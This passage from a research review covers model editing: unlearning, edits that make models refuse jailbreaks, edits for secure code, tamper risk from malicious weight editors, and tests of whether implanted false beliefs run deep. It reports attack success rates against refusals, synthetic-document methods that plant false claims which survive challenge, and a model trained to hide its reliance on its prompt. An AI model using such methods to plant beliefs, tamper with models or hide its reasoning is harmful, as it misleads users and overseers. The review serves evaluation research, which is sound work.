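Some of this is argument without experiments. For example, Barez and colleagues warn that a model might find new ways to make a dangerous substance after unlearning one of them, but they cite no test in which this happened. The finding that knowledge comes back after further training has much better support. It matters most when others can train the model, because the developer has either published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service.

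### Editing a model to refuse harmful requests

Sometimes a developer only wants the model to refuse. A chatbot can keep its knowledge of how to commit a crime, provided that it refuses to help even when users disguise the request.

DINM, an early method of this kind, fine-tunes the parts of a model most linked to toxic output. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVA* that such methods change too much of the model and so damage its general abilities. Their method treats a harmful word much as ROME and MEMIT treat the subject of a fact. A second language model picks out the word that carries the harmful intent, such as "hack". EVA then searches for a value that makes the model refuse, while penalising any change in its output for harmless requests. It uses MEMIT's formula to link the word's key to that value.

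For models that also accept images, EVA finds the part of the image most strongly connected to the harmful word and edits that part's key too. Editing one part is enough, and editing too many makes the model start to refuse harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues tested EVA against 18 sets of attacks on models that accept images. One set combined text and images to get past a model's refusals. It succeeded 53% of the time against LLaVA-1.5-7B before the edit and 13% afterwards. Against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its success rate fell from 35% to zero. Nearly all the other attacks on these two models succeeded at most 3% of the time after the edit. Fine-tuning on safety examples was about as effective. After fine-tuning, the combined attacks succeeded less often against LLaVA than they did after EVA (6%), but more often against Qwen (8%).

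Wang and colleagues call the damage to general abilities negligible, which slightly understates it. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the text-only version of EVA lowered the scores of four of five language models by 0.34 to 0.58 points and slightly raised the fifth. Mistral-7B's score for summarizing dialogues fell by about a fifth.

Their comparison on language models also does not test for the side effect one would most expect, which is that the model refuses harmless requests. EVA ties refusals to words such as "hack", so it might make a model refuse to explain how to protect an account from hackers. The comparison uses MT-Bench and seven other tests, which cover tasks such as summarizing and arithmetic and are not designed to detect such refusals.

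Llama 3 8B's XSTest score dropped after thousands of factual edits, which suggests that edits unrelated to harmful requests may affect refusals too. The lower score could reflect more harmful answers or more refusals of harmless requests, since XSTest counts both as failures. Either way, a developer who has corrected many facts cannot assume that the model's earlier safety results still hold.

### Editing a model to write safer code

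Language models learn to program partly from code with security flaws, and they reproduce some of these flaws. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model editing can correct this. It uses 710 functions with known flaws of nine types, each paired with its repaired version. Each edit aimed to make the model continue the code before the flaw with the first 50 tokens of the repair.

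They then gave the edited models unfinished programs and scanned the completions with CodeQL, a tool that detects security flaws. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three levels of output randomness. The last column gives the share of solutions that pass the tests on a separate set of programming problems.

| Method | Secure code, edited types of flaw | Secure code, other types | Working solutions |
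|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 67.7% | 53.6% | 35.6% |
| DINM | 79.2% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| UltraEdit | 73.5% | 53.7% | 35.0% |
| SafeEdit | 69.9% | 54.3% | 44.5% |

DINM produced the most secure code, but it nearly halved the number of working solutions. UltraEdit, which computes its change to the weights directly, did little damage to this model. Its gain was almost six percentage points on the flaws covered by the edits, but only 0.1 on other types. The model had apparently learned to avoid particular flaws rather than to write more secure code in general.

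Results varied a lot between models. Sun and colleagues report that editing often improved security by 15 to 25%. But the relative improvement on the edited types of flaw, averaged over all six models and three settings, was 11.3% with DINM and 6.5% with UltraEdit. Only 24 test prompts covered these types and 29 covered the others, so small differences in the table mean little.

Another weakness of the security score is that code can pass the scan without doing what the user asked for. With UltraEdit and the most random output, CodeGen-6B's score on the other types of flaw rose from 54.9% to 78.9%, but its share of working solutions fell from 14.0% to 2.5%. Some of the apparent gain in security may come from code that does less.

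SafeEdit is Sun and colleagues' attempt to repair the damage. It starts from a model that UltraEdit has edited and trains all the weights further on general coding examples. The loss is

L = L_std + μ ‖θ_edit − θᵉ_edit‖²

where L_std is the ordinary training loss on the coding examples, θ_edit stands for the weights that UltraEdit changed, and θᵉ_edit for their values just after the edit. The second term keeps the new training from undoing the edit, and μ sets its strength.

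SafeEdit's share of working solutions was 12 to 16 percentage points higher than UltraEdit's on average, depending on the setting. A stricter test counts code only if it works and two scanners find no flaw. On that test, all eight models tried scored higher with SafeEdit than unedited. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 45.9% to 52.9%.

Some of this improvement probably has nothing to do with the edit. SafeEdit's version of Llama 3.1 8B solves more programming problems than the original, which suggests that the extra coding practice helped by itself. SafeEdit was also compared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. With the least random output, SafeEdit's combined score for security and correctness was 2.5 points higher than LoRA's on Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0 points lower on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

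UltraEdit has trouble with new types of flaw, perhaps partly because an edit specifies an input and the wanted output but usually not why that output is right. That may be enough for a developer who wants to stop one known bad answer. Training that also teaches the reasons might do more to improve conduct in situations that nobody has listed, though Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Who else can edit the model

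Anyone who has a model's weights can edit it, for good or bad purposes. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, argue that editing suits malicious actors because it needs little computing power, works well, is widely available and is hard to notice. People can also share altered models through public collections without anyone verifying what has changed. Youssef and colleagues call for research on countermeasures and on models that resist tampering.

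Making models tamper-resistant conflicts with the aim of Editable Training, although Youssef and colleagues do not discuss the conflict in their summary of the argument. Sinitsin and colleagues wanted a network whose answers can be changed in a few gradient steps, which would have very little effect on a tamper-resistant model. Low drawdown, the main virtue of Editable Training, could also help an attacker, since a harmful edit with few side effects is harder to detect with general tests.

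The two aims lead to similar training procedures. Editable Training simulates edits during training so that later edits will succeed, while some of the defences that Barez and colleagues review simulate hostile changes to the model's weights so that real ones will fail. These defences are at an early stage, and existing ones need a lot of computation, make training less stable or reduce performance on harmless tasks.

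Editable Training mainly helps a developer correct mistakes if the developer keeps the weights private and does not let customers fine-tune the model. If the developer publishes the weights, every user gets the same easily edited model. A developer might try to make a model easy to correct on ordinary facts but hard to change on dangerous topics. The random-label experiments give some reason to doubt that this would work, because networks trained on arbitrary edits also became easier to edit in ways they had not been trained on.

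## Testing whether an edit has changed what the model believes

Most tests of an edit check whether the model gives the new answer to the original question or a paraphrase of it. Even this is harder than many papers suggest, since Yang, Sun and colleagues found a success rate of only 38.5% when models had to write their own answers. But if a developer corrects a drug dose, the model should also use the new dose when it writes a treatment plan, and keep to it when a user objects.

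Researchers often describe this larger goal as changing what the model believes. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*, point out that this makes model editing a case of belief revision, a problem philosophers have worked on for decades without finding a simple solution. Experimenters mostly set the philosophy aside. When Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, write that a model believes a fact, they mean only that it behaves as if it does, and the word is used in the same sense here.

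### Negated questions and true-or-false judgements

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" (it was French) and then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the edit worked, the model can continue with "French" or almost anything else, but not with "English". They also asked the edited models to judge whether the new statement was true or false.

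Nine locate-then-edit methods were run on two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four collections. The table gives the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B.

| Collection | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | New statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |

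The gap between answering and judging was wider on Qwen2.5-7B. After MEMIT applied edits from Multi-CounterFact, the model gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but called the new statement true only 37.3% of the time.

Liu and colleagues explain these failures by comparing editing to an adversarial attack. An attacker can make a classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. The noise exploits a shortcut in the network that is unrelated to what gibbons look like. Editing also looks for a small change that produces a chosen output, and its objective doesn't reward changes that respect the meaning of the sentence. The editor is trained on examples where it should output "English", with no examples where it shouldn't.

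The design of locate-then-edit methods makes this plausible. These models process each token using only the tokens before it, and the edit acts at the last token of the subject's name. The computation at "Darrieux" is therefore the same whether "is" or "is not" follows, and only the later layers can take the "not" into account. This may also be why the wording of the edit mattered little. When the researchers edited with "is not English" and then asked what the language is, Llama 3 8B still answered with the new word in 81.5% of MEMIT's edits.

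But a model may recall facts from ordinary training at the same place, in which case it could have the same trouble with "not". The obvious control is to give the negated sentences to the unedited model and count how often it completes them with the old answer, but Liu and colleagues did not do this. If the unedited Llama 3 8B wrongly continues "is not" with "French" about 70% of the time, an edited fact that fails 69.4% of the time behaves like a natural one. If the unedited model does so 5% of the time, the edit is shallow. Part of the problem may be general, because in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), models often misjudged negated text as containing false claims, and using AlphaEdit to insert negated facts helped only slightly.

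The failure is also less uniform than Liu and colleagues suggest when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four collections. On Wiki-CounterFact, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after "is not" in only 4 to 8% of cases, depending on the editing method. This doesn't mean that the model understood the negation, because in 76 to 81% of the negated sentences it still wrongly ranked the new answer as more probable than the old one.

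The true-or-false test is better evidence, because the researchers did run it on the unedited models. Their scoring is slightly harsh because they excluded statements that a model called true both before and after the edit, but counted those that went from true to false as failures. Unedited models should reject most of these invented statements, so the scoring can hardly explain a drop from 93.4% to 37.3%.

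Liu and colleagues argue that precise editing and full understanding are conflicting goals, but their experiments don't establish that. They tested only locate-then-edit methods, and they never gave an editor the positive and negated sentences together, with a different target for each. An editor trained on such pairs might pass the negation test, though it could still fail tests its training didn't cover.

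### Whether the old fact is still in the model

An edit could also fail in the opposite way, by hiding the old fact instead of removing it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested for this by trying to undo edits without knowing which facts had been edited.

ROME and MEMIT replace a weight matrix W with an edited version Ŵ. The researchers trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones with the same dimensions, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

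Ŵ ⊙ K

A zero in the mask switches a weight off, and a one leaves it as the editor set it. The training loss falls when the mask makes the old answer more probable than the new one. The loss also limits the number of zeros and penalizes any departure from the original model's output. The same mask had to work for thousands of different edits.

Before masking, the edited models gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. With the mask, they did so in 68 to 82% of edits not used in training, depending on the model and the editor. The mask switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one edited layer. Comparing only two answers is a weak test, but the models' most probable next word also matched the unedited model's in 60 to 78% of cases. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, so that the editor could not use the masked weights,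 the success rate of edits fell from 98% to 38%.

They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. On their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and attention in later layers responds so strongly that the original fact no longer reaches the output. The models' confidence fits this account. GPT-2 XL gave its original facts an average probability of 0.045, but after ROME it gave the edited facts 0.87. A fact that a model recalls with far more certainty than its other facts is probably stored differently.

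For facts the mask was not trained on, the old answers were probably still in the parts of the network that the editor never changed. The mask is unlikely to have supplied them itself, since one fixed set of zeros and ones would have to contain the right answer for hundreds of new subjects. These unseen facts came from the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, so the mask may work less well on other kinds. The finding also concerns ROME and MEMIT, so a developer can't assume that it holds for fine-tuning.

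Recovering some of these facts doesn't require access to the weights. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial prompts alone caused edited models to return to their original answers. For a developer who wants to remove knowledge, an edit that prompts can reverse is closer to a refusal than to a removal.

### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) presents the most thorough set of tests so far. The tests measure belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. One example is the false claim that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

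The first criterion is generality, which is whether the model applies the edited claim in tasks that don't mention it. To test a claim that baking requires a 450°F oven, researchers ask the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that believes the claim should program the oven for 450°F and budget for ovens that wear out sooner.

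The second criterion is robustness. To test it, the researchers tell the model that somebody has trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, ask it to find the errors in a text that contains the claim, and have a second language model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The researchers use truth probes to test the third criterion, internal representations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether a statement is true. The researchers train it on unrelated general knowledge, then apply it to the implanted claim and the fact it replaced.

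The researchers compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one claim at a time. The first was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on many generated documents that all treat the claim as true. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and similar texts, about 20 million tokens, for around $80. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

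AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim but not a coherent whole. The comparison is somewhat unfair because each claim came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. AlphaEdit can only link a subject to an object in a single sentence, so the researchers had to split the details into many small edits. Still, giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each edit brought no consistent improvement.

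Prompted models did well on generality and passed the standard truth probes on most claims, but they often dropped a claim when challenged. Passing a standard probe is therefore weak evidence of belief.

Document training did best, but its success depended on how plausible the claim was. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They then searched its activations for any single direction that separates true statements from false ones, including the implanted claims.

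| Type of claim | Example | Document-trained model under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Mostly kept the claim | Detected none |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf | Mostly kept the claim | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept the claim | Detected them |
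| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave it up | Detected them |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A test with only one of these tasks would have given a clear answer about whether the model believed the law, but the answer would have depended on the task chosen.

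Slocum and colleagues tested whether document training only teaches a model to play along with a claim. For comparison, they instructed an unedited model to pretend that the false claims were true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning, whereas the document-trained models held on to most claims. Longer reasoning did not help those models find the truth. Even a notice at the top of every training document saying that its contents were false made little difference, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge.

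With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making them more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved how well it applied the claim elsewhere. Tests that use only direct questions can therefore miss large differences in depth between edits.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the edits work in ordinary use, because the judging model scored only answers that clearly favoured one version. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report from their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, that models often recall an implanted fact when asked but ignore it in the tasks where it should matter. They got better results by writing documents closer to the intended task, such as documents about refactoring TypeScript code when the test involved doing that. This solves the practical problem,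 but it also means that the fact had not generalized very far from less closely matched documents.

A belief test also loses much of its value once somebody trains a model to pass it. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model to act on any claim they placed in a marked field of its prompt. At first, the model often revealed that it was relying on the prompt by citing it as a source. They then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt, and its scores rose. They acknowledge that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt, so they also decoded its middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". Many of these terms appeared when the original model processed a false claim, but few appeared when the trained model did. This difference is more reassuring than the scores because the reward did not depend on the decoded terms, but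 it is still indirect evidence.

### What a deeper change costs

With AlphaEdit, a developer can specify in advance which facts the update should leave unchanged, then compute the update from a formula. Document training adjusts weights throughout the model over millions of tokens without a list of facts to preserve, and the developer can find out what else has changed only by testing.

Some side effects are easy to notice. After Slocum and colleagues implanted a false claim about the ALS drug Relyvrio, the model mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. They made this less common by adding ordinary web pages to the training data and by starting each synthetic document with a tag, so that the model learned to bring up the claim mainly after that tag. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages as well, because they wanted the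 model to use the fact more often. These measures can therefore keep a fact out of related answers as well as unrelated ones. Højmark and Scheurer also found that 2 to 10% of responses from one of their models, gpt-oss-120b, trailed off into gibberish.

Other damage is harder to see. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional. After training on documents about an AI model's supposed habits, which were unrelated to Harry Potter, Qwen3-14B gave him a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The researchers call this reality drift. They also measured how decisively a model prefers one item to another, on a scale where 0 means it is indifferent between every pair.

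They argue that the damage arises because developers usually apply document training to a finished chat model, where it interferes with what earlier training had taught the model about being an assistant. Their alternative, grafting, trains on the documents at an earlier stage, before the model has learned to chat, and then adds the resulting change to the finished model:

θ_new = θ_chat + Δ

where Δ is the change in weights that the documents caused in the earlier version. The table shows averages over five false claims in Qwen3-14B. The gap between real and made-up is the difference, in percentage points, between the average probabilities of being real that the model gives to real things and to made-up ones.

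| Version of the model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Gap between real and made-up | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Document training on the chat model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

When the two versions believed the claims roughly equally, grafting avoided most of the damage, so much of the damage came from how developers apply document training rather than from the depth of the change. However, Nutter and colleagues matched the versions on open-ended questions about the claims, which doesn't guarantee that both would hold up equally well in a debate. Grafting also requires the earlier version of the model, which many developers who build on someone else's chat model don't have.

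Standard benchmarks may not reveal this kind of harm. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments on the smaller Qwen3-8B, document training on a single claim left scores on three benchmarks within noise of the original, but made the model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Nutter and colleagues, however, found a large drop in general ability, perhaps because their average score also covers following precise instructions and calling software tools.

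So far, the edits with the narrowest effects have been shallow, and the deeper ones have come from broad training whose side effects are hard to limit. Grafting shows that better methods can ease this trade-off. A shallow edit may be good enough for a rarely used fact, such as the name of a minister, but not when the model has to act on the correction in situations the developer has not foreseen.

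### Checks to run before relying on an edit

1. Put every test question to the unedited model too, and compare the answers one by one, not just the averages.
2. Let the model write complete answers, without supplying any part of the correct one.
3. Ask the edited question in negated form, and ask separately whether the old and the new statement are true.
4. Set tasks that depend on the fact but do not mention it, such as writing a program or estimating a cost.
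5. Argue for the old answer over several turns, and tell the model that its training contained an error.
6. If the purpose is to remove knowledge, try to recover it with adversarial prompts and a little further training, and after ROME or MEMIT also with a mask.
7. Look for damage far from the edited topic, including confusion between real and invented things, worse instruction following and changes in what the model refuses.
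8. Hold back some of these tests until the end, and do not use them to train the model or to choose between candidate edits.
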